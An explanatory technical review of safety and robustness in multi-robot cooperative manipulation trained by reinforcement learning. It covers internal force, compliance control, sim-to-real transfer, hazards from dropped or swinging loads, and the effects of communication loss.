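# Safety and robustness of multi-robot cooperative manipulation learned with reinforcement learning

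## How reinforcement learning trains several robots to move one object

In cooperative manipulation, two or more robots handle the same object at the same time, as when two arms lift a pot by its handles or a pair of wheeled robots carries a long board. Engineers can program such a team from equations for the robots and the load, or train it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out movements, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards movements that score well. Nearly all of these attempts take place in a simulator. The result is a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into motion commands. Each decision-maker in the team, usually one arm or one robot, is called an agent.

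Robots that share an object pose a different problem from robots that share only a workspace. In a shared workspace, each robot has its own job, and the team must avoid collisions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained mobile robots to build structures from blocks. Each robot carries its own block, so one that stops is at worst an obstacle. Robots that hold one object are mechanically linked. If one arm stops while the other keeps going, they squeeze, stretch or twist the object, which engineers call internal force, and a grip may fail. Standing still is not a safe fallback either, because a stationary robot still has to carry its share of the weight.

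### A two-arm lift, step by step

*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (Luo, Chen and Liu, 2026) includes a small task that has all the standard parts. Two UR5e arms, industrial robots with six joints each, lift a component by its two handles. The task runs in *robosuite* (2020), a simulation framework built on the MuJoCo physics engine.

Each arm's policy receives an observation four times a second, consisting only of the arm's own six joint angles, and returns an action consisting of three joint-velocity commands. After each action, the simulator computes a reward by adding a term that rises with the component's height to a term that falls as the component tilts. If one arm lifts its end alone, the height term rises but the tilt term falls. An episode runs for 200 actions, after which the simulator returns everything to its starting position. The episode ends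 early if the distance between the grippers changes by more than 2 cm. Luo and colleagues added this rule because squeezing or pulling hard could break something on a real bench, whereas in simulation the component at worst slips. One training run lasts 9,000 episodes.

A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was a good one. A sharp jerk may raise the component now and lose it half a second later. Training therefore uses a second network, the critic, which estimates the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s:

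Q(s, a) ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the algorithm uses the critic's own estimate for the next state s′ and action a′ to form a target, y = r + γQ(s′, a′), then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. Luo and colleagues keep two critics and use the lower estimate in y, since a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. The algorithm then adjusts the policy, which is the only part that runs on the robot, towards actions with higher estimates.

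The reward is the algorithm's only description of the task, and it is easy to get wrong. In *CLAS*, Aljalbout, Karl and van der Smagt (2022) found that one arm could get the maximum reward in robosuite's standard two-arm lift task by tilting the pot and raising it slightly off the table, because the task allowed 30 degrees of tilt. They cut the limit to 10 degrees, required a higher lift, and had a person steer the arms to check that one arm could no longer get the reward by itself. Neither their reward nor the one in the UR5e task includes a term for force.

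### Several learners at once

When one arm learns alone, the same action in the same state leads, on average, to the same result throughout training. This is no longer true when two arms learn at once, because the result also depends on the other arm's behavior, which changes as it learns. Suppose the left arm has learned to lift a pot gently because the right arm lifts slowly. A thousand episodes later, the right arm lifts faster, and the same gentle lift tips the pot. Researchers call this change in results non-stationarity, and it makes learning unstable.

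When several robots learn at once, each faces partners whose behaviour keeps changing. Ding, Koh and colleagues (2020) met this problem early, in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Robot Object Manipulation*, with two simulated Sawyer arms and one learner per arm. They rewarded the arms for bringing their grippers to the target and for holding the object at the right angle, and tried two ways of dividing those goals between the arms. In the simple version of their method, each arm learns much as it would alone. This version is not guaranteed to converge, as they acknowledge, but it reached 80% success within 8,000 episodes. A second version steered the arms towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither arm gains by changing its policy alone. Its results depended more on how the reward was divided. Giving every robot a copy of the same policy does not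 remove the problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global State Prediction* (2023) points out that training changes all the copies together, so each robot still faces changing partners.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sorts the possible arrangements into three. In one, a central policy reads every sensor and commands every robot, so there is a single learner and no non-stationarity. *SimDuoReal* (2026) controls two arms with dexterous hands this way. However, the joint observation and action spaces grow exponentially with the number of agents, and every sensor reading must reach the policy and every command must reach its robot. Independent learners don't need this communication and make the fewest assumptions, but they are fully exposed to non-stationarity.

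Centralised training with decentralised execution sits between these, and Amato calls it the most common choice. During training, the critic receives information from all the agents, while each policy receives only what its own robot will have during execution. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts any information unavailable at execution as centralised, including the other agents' policies. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the extra information steadies learning even as partners change their behaviour. In the example of the tipped pot, a critic with both arms' readings can attribute the tilt to the faster right arm. *DeReCo* (Shibata, Sota and colleagues, 2026) trains two wheeled, one-armed robots to lift a board. Its critic also receives the object's mass, friction and shape, which no robot could measure directly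 in a real room. Each policy receives 27 numbers from its own side and nothing about its partner's grip or forces.

There is little evidence on which arrangement works best, and the answer depends on team size. Aljalbout and colleagues note that two six-jointed arms need twelve joint-velocity commands, but six numbers describe the total force and torque on the object, however many arms hold it. They therefore trained a network to compress the team's commands into a small shared set of numbers, called the central latent action space, and gave each robot a decoder that turns those numbers into its own joint commands. In simulation, an ordinary central policy could lift the object with two arms but not with four. Independent learners, and separate policies with a shared critic, struggled with both lifts, while the latent-action method solved every task.

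Luo and colleagues saw no such difference with two arms. Eight of ten training runs succeeded with a central policy, and eight of ten succeeded with separate learners that estimated each other's actions. Ten runs per method are too few to reveal a modest gap, and the two failures with each method show how much success depends on the random start. The stronger argument against central control comes from larger teams. *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (Pandit, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) found it impractical to train a central policy for four humanoids carrying a bed.

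Success rates also do not show that the policies in the UR5e lift receive joint angles but no information about the component. If the component slipped from the right gripper, the left arm's policy would receive no direct measurement of the slip and would carry on lifting.

### Simulation and what it leaves out

In *Bi-Manual Block Assembly via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Kataoka, Chung and colleagues (2023) show why researchers train these systems in simulation. Two xArm6 arms must join three magnetic blocks into a U. Learning this takes about a billion steps, or some 3,000 days of continuous robot operation. With 4,000 processors generating simulated experience, a billion steps took eight hours.

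Simulated robots differ from real ones, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys research on these differences. Sometimes the simulation leaves out a part. Luo and colleagues' simulated gripper lacked a coupler that the real one has, so a policy that gripped gently in simulation could squeeze too hard on the real robot. They tightened the 2 cm limit to 1.5 cm and then 1 cm, and trained for another 200,000 steps.

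Teams of robots face a timing mismatch between simulation and reality that single robots do not. In the simulator Zhao and colleagues used for training, all robots finish each action together. In reality, turning takes longer than driving straight, so some robots are still busy when the next command is due. Their policies built the target structure in about 97% of attempts in the training simulator, but in 47% in a slower, more realistic simulator that let actions finish at different times. These robots do not hold a shared load, but if two arms were gripping one object, the same mismatch would put force on the arms.

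The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies masses, friction, delays and sensor noise from episode to episode so that the policy has to tolerate a range of values that may include the real ones. Kataoka and colleagues added random errors of about 1 cm to the block positions that the policy received in training. They also applied the same fixed delay and smoothing to the joint commands in simulation and on the real arms, so that the joints behaved alike in both. In 20 hardware trials of each combination, the arms completed the U 50% of the time with both measures, 10% with the matched joint commands alone, and 0% with the noise alone or with neither. Training took about 1.8 times as long with the noise. Because the noise averaged zero, it did not train the policy to handle a camera that is consistently off to one side.

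Randomisation gets harder as teams grow. Zhao and colleagues observe that the relations between agents need varying too, and that too much variation produces policies so cautious that they fail at the task. In their realistic simulator, randomisation raised the success rate only from 47% to 50%, a difference well within the spread between runs. Restarting training from awkward states recorded in that simulator raised it to 67%, and combining the two methods raised it to 77%.

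### From camera to motor

A policy is one of several stages in controlling the robots. The table lists the stages a command passes through in the work cell of Kataoka and colleagues, with typical faults at each.

| Link | What it passes on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Images from three cameras, 30 per second | An arm blocks the view; someone knocks a camera |
| Block tracking | Position and orientation of each block, from printed markers, unfiltered | Noise, fixed offset, missing or old readings |
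| Joint sensors | Joint and gripper positions of both arms | Wrong zero point; late data |
| Policy | Joint velocities and gripper widths, 4 per second | Late output; a bad command in an unfamiliar state |
| Interpolation | Joint positions, 100 per second | Arms out of step; a sudden jump between commands |
| Joint controllers and motors | Motion of each joint | Lag; an overload fault that stops one arm |
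| Grippers | Force on the block | Slip, or too tight a grip |

In a decentralised team, each robot has its own chain, plus a link for whatever the robots exchange. These chains often share components. The wheeled robots of Shibata and colleagues run independent policies, but one motion-capture system, a set of cameras around the room, supplies both with the position of the object and of their grippers. The humanoids of Pandit and colleagues also depend on external motion capture. If such a system fails, every robot loses track of the object at the same moment. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and giving each robot its own policy does not prevent it.

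### Robustness and safety

Robustness is how well a policy keeps doing its task when conditions differ from the nominal ones, while safety concerns harm. A policy can avoid harm by never moving, but then it is useless. Completing 99 of 100 lifts would be a good research result, but the policy may still injure someone by dropping the load in the failed lift.

Aljalbout and colleagues tested robustness by pushing the pot with random forces during a simulated four-arm lift, with ten runs per setting and the best-trained policy of each type. Without pushes, independent learners succeeded in 70% of runs, and both the shared-critic policies and the latent-action method succeeded in all of them. At forces of 200 to 250 in the simulator's units, independent learners succeeded in 0% of runs, shared-critic policies in 40% and the latent-action method in 100%. In the strongest range, the rates were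 0%, 20% and 60%, respectively. We can learn little about safety from these results because the lifting tasks fasten the pot's handles to the arms and remove the gripper fingers, so the accident that matters most, a dropped load, could not happen.

In the block-assembly tests on real robots, an operator stopped the arms whenever they behaved unsafely and marked the trial as a failure. A misplaced block also counted as a failure, so the success rate does not show how often the operator had to intervene, which is the measure relevant to safety.

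The two aims can also conflict. Kataoka and colleagues penalised the policy in training for pressing blocks too hard against the floor. With the loosest force limit, the policy needed 840 million steps to reach 90% success. With a much tighter limit it needed 1,420 million, and with the tightest it never learned the task. But policies trained with loose limits often tripped current faults on the real arms, so the team chose a value in between. The training penalty discourages hard contact but does not cap the force once the robot is running.

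### What teams have done on hardware

Reinforcement learning was used on real two-arm robots before 2020. Kataoka and colleagues cite a two-arm pick-up from 2017 and towel folding from 2019. The 2020 work by Ding and colleagues and the 2022 latent-action method, which split control among several agents, were tested only in simulation. In their 2022 review, *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams*, Wang, Damani and colleagues could cite cooperative behaviour only from AI benchmarks and from motion and path planning. In 2023, Kataoka and colleagues believed they were the first to show joint-level control by deep reinforcement learning on a real two-arm manipulation task.

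By 2026 several groups had real robots handling one object together. Luo and colleagues ran both their central and their separate policies on two UR5e arms. Each lift took about 24 seconds, and they saw no squeezing or tearing, but they don't report the number of trials. *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation* (2026) extends the approach to three UR5e arms that raise a disk. *HCLM* (2026) describes two four-legged robots with arms that carry a rigid rod in simulation, and also reports hardware deployments. Pandit and colleagues had two humanoids carry a cardboard box, but they don't report a success count.

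Shibata and colleagues reported five trials each with a board and a frame, both longer than any object used in training. Their robots brought the board to within 10 cm of the target in all five trials and the frame in four, missing that threshold by 1 cm in the other. The comparison method had succeeded 68% of the time with unfamiliar shapes in simulation. Here it gripped and lifted the object in all ten trials but never reached the target, and the frame tipped over after being lifted.

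## Internal force: how a coordination error becomes a hazard

Two arms hold a beam, one at each end. If the left arm pushes right with 30 newtons (N), about the weight of 3 kg, and the right arm pushes left with 30 N, the arms squeeze the beam but it stays where it is. If the left arm raises its push to 40 N, the extra 10 N accelerates the beam to the right, and roughly 30 N still squeezes it. The sum of the two forces moves the beam, while the part that cancels out only loads the beam and the grips.

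### The grasp matrix

The same division works for any number of arms, and for twisting as well as pushing. Suppose arm i applies a force fᵢ and a torque tᵢ at a point rᵢ, measured from the object's centre of mass. The net force on the object is the sum of all the fᵢ, and the net torque is the sum of all the terms tᵢ + rᵢ × fᵢ. Engineers write both sums as one equation:

w = G f

Here f lists every contact force and torque, w is the net load on the object, and G is the grasp matrix, which depends only on where the arms hold the object. With two firm grips, f contains twelve numbers and w only six, so many different sets of contact forces produce the same net load. Internal forces are the sets that G maps to zero:

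G f_int = 0

Adding such a set to f changes the stress in the object but not its motion. In *A Generalized Theory of Load Distribution in Redundantly-actuated Robotic Systems*, Flight and Gosselin (2026) call these loads "invisible to the net wrench". A wrench is a force and torque taken together.

Internal force is a problem for policies trained on an object's motion. A reward for height and tilt cannot discourage squeezing, because squeezing a rigid object changes neither. In *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation*, each of the three policies receives its own arm's joint angles, the disk's height and tilt, and a two-number estimate of what the other arms are doing to the disk. A network computes that estimate from the disk's height and tilt, so none of the inputs measures how hard the arms squeeze the disk.

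Even with a force sensor on every gripper, engineers disagree about how much of the measured force is internal. If two arms push an object in the same direction, one with 3 N and the other with 7 N, older formulas give 2 N of internal force because they assume that each arm should supply half of the total. Erhart and Hirche, in *Internal force analysis and load distribution for cooperative multi-robot manipulation*, argue that there is none, since both forces contribute entirely to the motion. Flight and Gosselin find no consensus after decades of work, and they report errors in Erhart and Hirche's formula, including a missing constraint. Anyone who sets a limit on internal force therefore has to state the formula as well as the number. The dispute matters less when arms work directly against each other, because all of these formulas count the whole contact force as internal if the net load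 is zero.

### From position error to force

Suppose the controllers aim for gripper positions that are closer together than the beam is long, by a distance δ. The arms and the beam must then all give a little. If the squeeze is F, the left arm deflects by F/k₁, the right arm by F/k₂, and the beam shortens by F/k_b, where each k is a stiffness in newtons per metre. These deflections add up to δ, which gives

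F = kδ, with 1/k = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + 1/k_b

Internal force is roughly stiffness, k, times relative position error. The softest part has the most influence on k, so one soft arm can limit the force even if its partner is stiff. The rule leaves out damping and inertia, and it stops applying once a grip slips or a motor reaches its torque limit. Erhart and Hirche describe a similar relation for accelerations, in which internal force appears only when the commanded accelerations would change the spacing that the object imposes on the grippers.

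Suppose two arms carry a beam lengthwise at 0.1 m/s. If the front arm stops and the rear arm keeps moving for 50 ms, the mismatch is 5 mm (0.1 m/s × 0.05 s). With an assumed stiffness of 1,500 N/m, the squeeze is 7.5 N, which most objects would survive. With an assumed 20,000 N/m, it is 100 N. The lower stiffness is consistent with Luo and colleagues' simulated lift, where limiting changes in gripper spacing to 2 cm kept the force below 30 N.

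The force grows as long as the mismatch does. At four commands a second, as in that lift, an arm could keep moving for 250 ms before its next command. The mismatch would then reach 25 mm, which means 37.5 N for the soft pair. The rule gives 500 N for the stiff pair, though something would probably slip, break or shut down before the force got that high.

Simulations of *HCLM*, the pair of four-legged robots with arms, produced forces of about this size. The researchers added uncoordinated drift to the grippers' planned paths to imitate camera jitter and errors in the robots' estimates of their own position. When the grippers tracked those paths rigidly, internal force exceeded 50 N in a handover and 80 N while the robots carried a rod, and the tasks failed. In simulation, a controller relieved this build-up by splitting the contact forces with the grasp matrix, then adding a velocity to each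 gripper's target so that the gripper yielded to the squeeze. On the real robots, however, the researchers ran the handover without force regulation because of sensing limits. Only the leg control used reinforcement learning, while the policy that planned the gripper paths learned from human demonstrations.

### Softer arms and what they cost

Engineers can make an arm softer in software. Impedance control makes the gripper behave as if a spring and damper connected it to its target, with a stiffness the engineer chooses. Admittance control, used in *HCLM*, measures force and moves the target in response. Force control aims for a set force and lets the position change to reach it.

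A soft arm follows its path less exactly than a stiff one. In *A Projected Inverse Dynamics Approach for Dual-arm Cartesian Impedance Control* (2017), a real two-armed robot moved a box in a circle without being given its mass, and the box always hung below its intended position. The sag depends on the stiffness. In the beam example, with equal arms and a rigid beam, each soft arm has a stiffness of 3,000 N/m. If that stiffness also applies vertically, a 4 kg beam would sag by about 6.5 mm, compared with 0.5 mm for the stiff arms.

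A soft system produces less force for a given error, but it stores more energy at a given force. At 100 N, the soft pair would have deflected by 67 mm and would hold about 3.3 joules, compared with 5 mm and 0.25 joules for the stiff pair. If the beam snapped at that force, the soft arms would spring much further.

Engineers can avoid part of the trade-off by making an arm soft in some directions and stiff in others. *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) tested this on one real arm and five mechanisms, with ten trials per mechanism. The controller was stiff in the directions the mechanism could move and soft in the blocked ones. Averaged over the mechanisms, peak force in the blocked directions was 30% lower than under uniform stiffness. On a crank, the peak fell, but the force integrated over time in the blocked directions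 was 14% higher than under uniform stiffness, because the free direction turned with the handle while the controller's stiff directions stayed fixed.

The equivalent for two arms holding a beam is to be soft along the line between the grippers and stiff in the motions the arms make together. *A Decoupling Scheme for Force Control in Cooperative Multi-Robot Manipulation Tasks* applies the same idea to forces, controlling the internal force separately from the force that moves the object. The crank result suggests a risk for such schemes, because the line between the grippers turns whenever the beam does.

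### What the policy commands

The type of action a learned policy outputs affects this trade-off. With joint-velocity commands, as in the two-arm lift of Luo and colleagues and the three-arm study, each joint's own controller applies as much torque as it needs, up to its limit, to maintain the commanded speed. The stiffness therefore comes from the joint controllers, and the policy cannot change it. Velocity errors also accumulate. If the two grippers approach each other at just 1 mm/s, the mismatch grows by a millimetre every second until a later command corrects it. A cap on joint speed slows this growth but does not limit how large the mismatch can become.

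With a compliant pose target, the policy sends a position and orientation, and an impedance controller pulls the gripper towards that pose as a spring would. The spring force is the stiffness times the distance between gripper and target, so capping the distance also caps the force. At 3,000 N/m, a target never more than 1 cm away gives at most 30 N from the spring. An engineer can enforce this cap outside the policy with one line of code, which is a good reason to prefer this kind of action for shared loads.

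Some policies also set the stiffness. In *DyWA* (2025), which trains one arm to move objects without grasping them, each action contains a change of gripper pose, seven position gains (the stiffness of each joint) and seven damping factors. *DA-VIL* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the stiffness of two arms holding one object to suit its mass and size. Such policies can stiffen the arms at the wrong moment, so the gains need limits too.

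*Compliance for Free* (2026) gives some evidence that such control helps on hardware, though the task was wiping off ink and no two robots shared a load. A policy that outputs compliance removed more ink than a fixed-stiffness policy, and its average peak force was 8.6 N lower than the fixed-stiffness policy's 34.9 N. It triggered one protective stop in 24 runs, compared with six for the fixed-stiffness policy. That difference is suggestive, but 24 runs per policy are too few to rule out chance. Another controller in the comparison used even less force but removed less than half as much ink, so low force alone is weak evidence of a good controller.

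Most learned systems have no such control over force. *OmniUMI* (2026) points out that they usually command a gripper by position, often just open or closed, so the training data hardly represent grip force. This criticism concerns the fingers of a single gripper, but it also applies to the force between two arms whenever the policy neither measures nor commands that force.

### Too little squeeze

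It would be simple if the right amount of internal force were zero. Verginis, Zelazo and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Cooperative Manipulation via Internal Force Regulation*, note that many tasks need some of it to prevent loss of contact, while too much can damage the object and wastes effort. A gripper closed around a handle supplies its own hold. If two robots press flat pads against the sides of a box, the force between the robots is the only thing holding it up. Friction must carry the weight, so each pad must press with at least

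F = mg / 2μ

where m is the mass, g is gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. With an assumed μ of 0.5, a 2 kg box needs about 20 N from each side and a 15 kg box about 150 N.

In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport*, Pandit, Shrestha and Fern (2025) trained four-legged robots to carry boxes in this way without communication. In simulation, when two robots stood on one side of the box and one on the other, the pair together pressed about as hard as the single robot, so the policy had learned to balance the forces on the box. Training covered masses of up to 2 kg. At 15 kg, far above that range, the team dropped the box or failed to lift it in 18% of simulated runs when each robot continuously received the position of its contact point, and in 60% when the robots received that position only at the start. The hardware tests used boxes of 1 to 2 kg for safety.

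Model-based controllers can set the squeezing force explicitly. *Prioritized Hierarchical Compliance Control for Dual-Arm Robot Stable Clamping* (2021) chooses an internal force large enough to keep the contacts within their friction limits. In the 2017 impedance experiments, the robot squeezed the box harder when someone pushed the box down or added weights. That is the right response to extra load, but a person trapped under the box would also load it, and the same controller would squeeze harder.

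Coordination errors can cause drops on real arms too. *Image-Based Visual Servoing for Enhanced Cooperation of Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2024) compared a controller that synchronises the two arms' poses with one that steers by camera. At the higher of two speeds, the object slid or fell on two of three paths with either controller alone. An equal blend of the two carried it along all three. The experiments measured interaction forces, but the controllers were not learned. The force figures for learned teams come from simulation, and Luo and colleagues report no force readings from their real arms.

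### Routes to injury

A touch-sensitive skin or bumper often protects a single robot by stopping it on contact. The table shows how the mechanics above apply to such a sensor when it is fitted to the arms but not to the load.

| Route to injury | What happens | Would the skin notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage | Squeezing, stretching or twisting breaks the object, and pieces fly or fall | No, since nothing outside touches the arms |
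| Slip and drop | Too little squeeze or a sudden jolt defeats friction | No, unless the load hits an arm on its way down |
| Swing | One arm stops or loses its grip, and a long load pivots about the other hold | No, if the load's free end hits the person |
| Trapping | The load presses a person against a wall | No, since the person touches only the load |
| Added moving mass | Arms and load strike a person together | Only if an arm makes the contact, and only once the impact has begun |

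These accidents can be serious even when the arms move slowly. A load dropped from 1.36 m, the target height in the three-arm lift, hits the floor at about 5 m/s, roughly 50 times the arm speed in the beam example. A load can also move faster than the arms when it swings. Suppose two arms hold a 2 m board near its middle, half a metre apart. If one arm stops and its grip lets the board turn while the other moves sideways at 0.1 m/s, the end farthest from the stopped arm moves at 0.25 m/s.

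The grips join the arms and the load into one body, so their moving masses add up. In the equations of Verginis and colleagues, the inertia of the joined system is the object's inertia plus a contribution from every arm. If two arms each act like 10 kg at the gripper and the load weighs 20 kg, the joined system has four times the kinetic energy of one arm moving at the same speed, and the same braking force needs four times the distance to stop it.

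Some arms detect collisions from unexpected joint torque, which needs no tactile skin and can respond to contact through the load, but this works less well in a team. If a trapped person pushes back on the load with 100 N and two arms share that force equally, each arm registers only 50 N. A threshold that suits one arm therefore trips at twice the contact force with two arms, and at four times with four. The load also presses harder for each millimetre it advances. In the beam example, the soft pair has a stiffness of 1,500 N/m when the arms squeeze against each other, but 6,000 N/m when both push the same way against a person, because their stiffnesses add.

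The squeeze complicates detection further. If the grip needs 50 N of internal force, each arm's force threshold must be higher than that, or the team will stop on every lift. Flight and Gosselin list biased force sensors among the harms of internal loads. In principle, a monitor can use the grasp matrix G to separate the squeeze from outside contact. Internal forces cancel in the net load G f, which must equal what the object's weight and motion require plus any force from its surroundings. The monitor can subtract the expected part and treat the remainder as outside contact. But it needs the object's mass, its acceleration, the grip positions and force readings from every arm at the same instant, so no arm can do this from its own readings alone.

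## Communication loss

A monitor that compares force readings from every arm needs a communication link to receive them. Many robot teams with learned controllers also use links for more basic purposes, such as coordinating when to lift. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025), two four-legged robots with arms carried a 2 kg box while exchanging data over a network, and they succeeded in all three initial runs. The network was working during these runs, so they don't show how the robots would behave if it began to fail.

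### Single losses, bursts and outages

Communication loss means that a message never arrives. In a single loss, one message is lost but the messages before and after it arrive. In a burst, several consecutive messages are lost before the link recovers. In an outage, or total loss, no messages arrive for the rest of the task.

The average loss rate does not show these differences. Suppose an arm sends its partner 20 messages a second, and the link loses 10% of them. If each loss is independent of the others, five or more consecutive losses occur about once every hour and a half. If the same 10% are lost in bursts of ten, the partner receives nothing for half a second every five seconds. In the beam example, where one arm stops while the other continues at 0.1 m/s, the mismatch grows by 5 mm during a single lost message and by 5 cm during a burst of ten. By the stiffness rule, these correspond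 to forces of 7.5 N and 75 N for the soft pair of arms.

A robot cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one, so engineers have to decide how long the robot should wait. Yang and Liew (2025), in *Multi-robot Rigid Formation Navigation via Synchronous Motion and Discrete-time Communication-Control Optimization*, make this choice explicit for wheeled robots that hold a formation while carrying a load. In each control cycle, a lead robot measures how far the others have drifted and sends each one a corrected velocity. The followers wait until a fixed deadline in the cycle, then all apply their new velocities together. Wi-Fi resends lost packets automatically, so a command counts as received if any copy arrives before the deadline. A later deadline can therefore reduce the number of lost commands, but it makes the followers wait longer to apply them.

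In one method that involves no learning, a follower that misses a command continues at the velocity planned for the whole formation, and the lead robot corrects the resulting error in the next cycle. On real robots moving at 0.1 m/s, this kept spacing errors within 6.9 cm, which may be good enough for a board lying on top of the robots. But with the same error, two arms gripping a beam would squeeze it with about 100 N, even at the lower stiffness.

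### What the messages carry

A team may need up to six kinds of message. For each kind, the table lists a reasonable substitute to use when the message doesn't arrive, and a case in which that substitute fails.

| Message | Substitute | When the substitute goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's state, such as joint angles or speed | Predict it from the last value | The partner stalls, but the predicted partner keeps moving |
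| Partner's action, the command it is about to carry out | Hold the last one, or predict the next | The partner changes direction |
| Common motion command, which sets how the object should move | Hold the last one briefly, then slow down | One robot misses a change that the others receive |
| Start signal | Wait | The partner lifts alone and tilts the object |
| Position and orientation of the shared object | Predict them from the robot's own motion | The object slips in the grip |
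| Stop signal | None, unless the team replaces it with a repeated signal to continue | The robot treats a lost stop signal as permission to go on |

The start signal matters because a robot that relies on watching its partner always reacts late. Yang and Liew describe two robots holding a panel between them. If the leader starts moving without warning, the follower stands still until its next measurement. At a speed of 0.1 m/s and with a 100 ms control cycle, the gap between them changes by 1 cm before the follower can respond. Pandit and colleagues' four-legged robots carry boxes without communicating, but even they receive a timing signal that keeps them in step.

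The worst case for the common motion command is that only some robots miss it. If one robot misses an instruction to slow down, it pushes against the others. If every robot misses it, they all continue together and the grips carry no extra force, although the load may hit something.

A robot normally receives no stop signal, so silence could mean that all is well or that the link is dead. To avoid this ambiguity, engineers send each robot a regular message that permits motion. A watchdog timer stops the robot when the message no longer arrives. But if one arm stops because its own receiver failed, its partner has to stop too, or the arms will squeeze or stretch the load.

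### Filling in for a missing message

A policy has a fixed number of inputs, so when a message is missing, software has to put something in its place. *Message-Dropout* (2019) used zeros. This is risky for robots that share a load, because a speed of zero normally means that the partner has stopped. A policy could then brake because of a radio fault, or learn to ignore zeros and miss a real stall. An extra input that marks the message as missing would remove the ambiguity.

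Whatever the substitute, a policy handles missing messages better if some were missing during training. In *Message-Dropout*, when half of the links failed, policies trained with randomly dropped messages did better than both policies trained without dropped messages and policies that never communicated. When every link failed, however, the policies that had never communicated did best. The policies trained with dropped messages still relied on the messages that got through.

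*Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) varied the amount of communication more finely and also found that dropping information during training helped most when little was available during execution. The benefit was not reliable enough to make this standard practice, so the researchers recommended treating it as a setting to tune for each task.

*Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) suggests why a policy can lose many messages without much harm. One agent had to move to a target that only another agent knew, and the pair still learned the task when 25% of the messages were replaced with zeros. The researchers attribute this to the moving agent knowing its own velocity, which lets it keep going in the same direction, usually the right one. Two arms carrying a beam in a straight line could also tolerate lost messages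 this way, but they would have problems when the motion changes, for example at a corner or when one of them stops.

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to two-arm robots, but with camera images instead of messages. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) trained a policy for both arms from human demonstrations, withholding selected inputs during part of the training. The test blanked all three cameras for a random 10% of the policy's decisions. Each blackout was independent of the last, so long gaps were rare, and the chance of three given consecutive decisions all being blank was one in a thousand.

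### Two systems without a robot-to-robot link

Message loss cannot harm a policy that needs no messages. Several groups describe their teams as working without communication, which may mean that the robots exchange no data with each other or that each robot receives no data from any outside source.

The UR5e lift of Luo and colleagues comes close to the stricter meaning. During training, each arm's critic needs the other arm's action as an input, but the researchers assumed that the arms could not share their actions. They therefore added a small network that estimates the partner's three joint-velocity commands from its six joint angles. The critic receives 18 numbers: both arms' joint angles, its own arm's action and the partner's estimated action. This method, AEN-TD3, is the one that matched the central policy's success rate in training.

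The critic and the estimator are not used after training. Each policy computes its arm's commands from that arm's joint angles. Luo and colleagues conclude from the hardware lifts that the estimator compensates for missing information, but it does not help control the arms during a lift. They also list robustness to latency, noise and limited bandwidth among the method's benefits. None of their reported tests drops or delays a message, and the two policies have no communication link that could fail. The results show that two arms can lift this component without a link while both are working normally.

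Even in this system, the policies' commands have to reach the arms. Each policy produces four commands a second and the real arms need 20, so software spreads each command over five cycles and interpolates between one command and the next. To guard against sudden jerks, the software also discards any command that differs too much from the one before. If it discards one arm's command and passes the other's, the effect on the load is the same as if a message had been lost.

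If the right arm stalls halfway through the lift, the left arm will probably keep lifting until something slips, breaks or trips a force limit. The left arm's policy has no input for its partner or for the component, so the stall can affect its commands only if the load displaces the left arm's own joints, and a stiff joint controller resists that displacement.

In training, the simulator ended an episode when the distance between the grippers changed by 2 cm. Luo and colleagues later tightened this limit because the simulated gripper lacked a part. The same check could run on the real arms, but a single computer would need both gripper positions, which requires the kind of communication link the design avoids. Measuring distance is also a poor way to detect a stall during a lift. With the grippers half a metre apart, one could rise 14 cm above the other before the distance between them grew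 by 2 cm. Comparing their heights would detect the stall much sooner.

The humanoids of Pandit and colleagues exchange nothing with each other either, but they depend on far more from outside. Their system is called decMHT, short for decentralised multi-humanoid transport. Fifty times a second, each robot's policy combines readings from the robot's own body with three external inputs:

- the position and orientation of the part of the object it should hold, which motion capture supplies on the real robots
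- a command for how that part of the object should move
- a flag that tells the robot to hold the object or to let go

A planner outside the robots sets the motion of the whole object, and each robot's command is calculated from that motion. During a turn, a robot's target velocity is the object's velocity plus the turning rate multiplied by the robot's distance from the reference point. In simulation, the object turned at up to 0.3 radians a second, so a robot 1 m from the centre of the turn had to move at up to 0.3 m/s. If that robot missed the instruction to turn for half a second at the top rate, it would be 15 cm out of position relative to its partners.

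The flags also control handovers. The planner signals the receiving robot to grip the box, and signals the other to release it once the receiving robot has made contact. If the planner sent the release signal at a fixed time instead, and the receiving robot missed its flag, neither robot would be holding the box.

Pandit and colleagues ran 1,000 eight-second simulated episodes for each team size, with 1 kg of load per robot. The policy had been trained with at most two robots.

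| Robots | Picked up (%) | Dropped, or a robot lost contact (%) | Average tilt (degrees, root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 97.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 98.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

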